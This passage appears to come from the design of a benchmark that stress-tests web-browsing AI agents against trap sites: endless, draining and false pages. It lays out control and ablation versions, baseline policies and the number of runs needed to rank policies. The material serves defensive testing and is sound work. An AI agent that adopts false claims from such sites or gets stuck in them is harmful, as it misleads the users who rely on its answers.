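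Each task needs five versions. The control replaces every endless, draining or false site with a barren one that has the same title and snippet. Three versions each restore one kind of trap, and the last restores all of them, because defences can interfere with one another. A tight page limit protects an agent from endless sites but may stop it before it has checked a false claim. A rule that requires more checks may lead it to more draining pages.

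The tester should run simple policies for comparison, such as leaving every site after a fixed number of pages, and should generate new worlds regularly so that developers can't tune their agents to one. Ranking policies reliably would take several hundred runs of each policy. If one policy adopts false answers in 20% of 100 runs and another in 10%, the difference is only about two standard errors.
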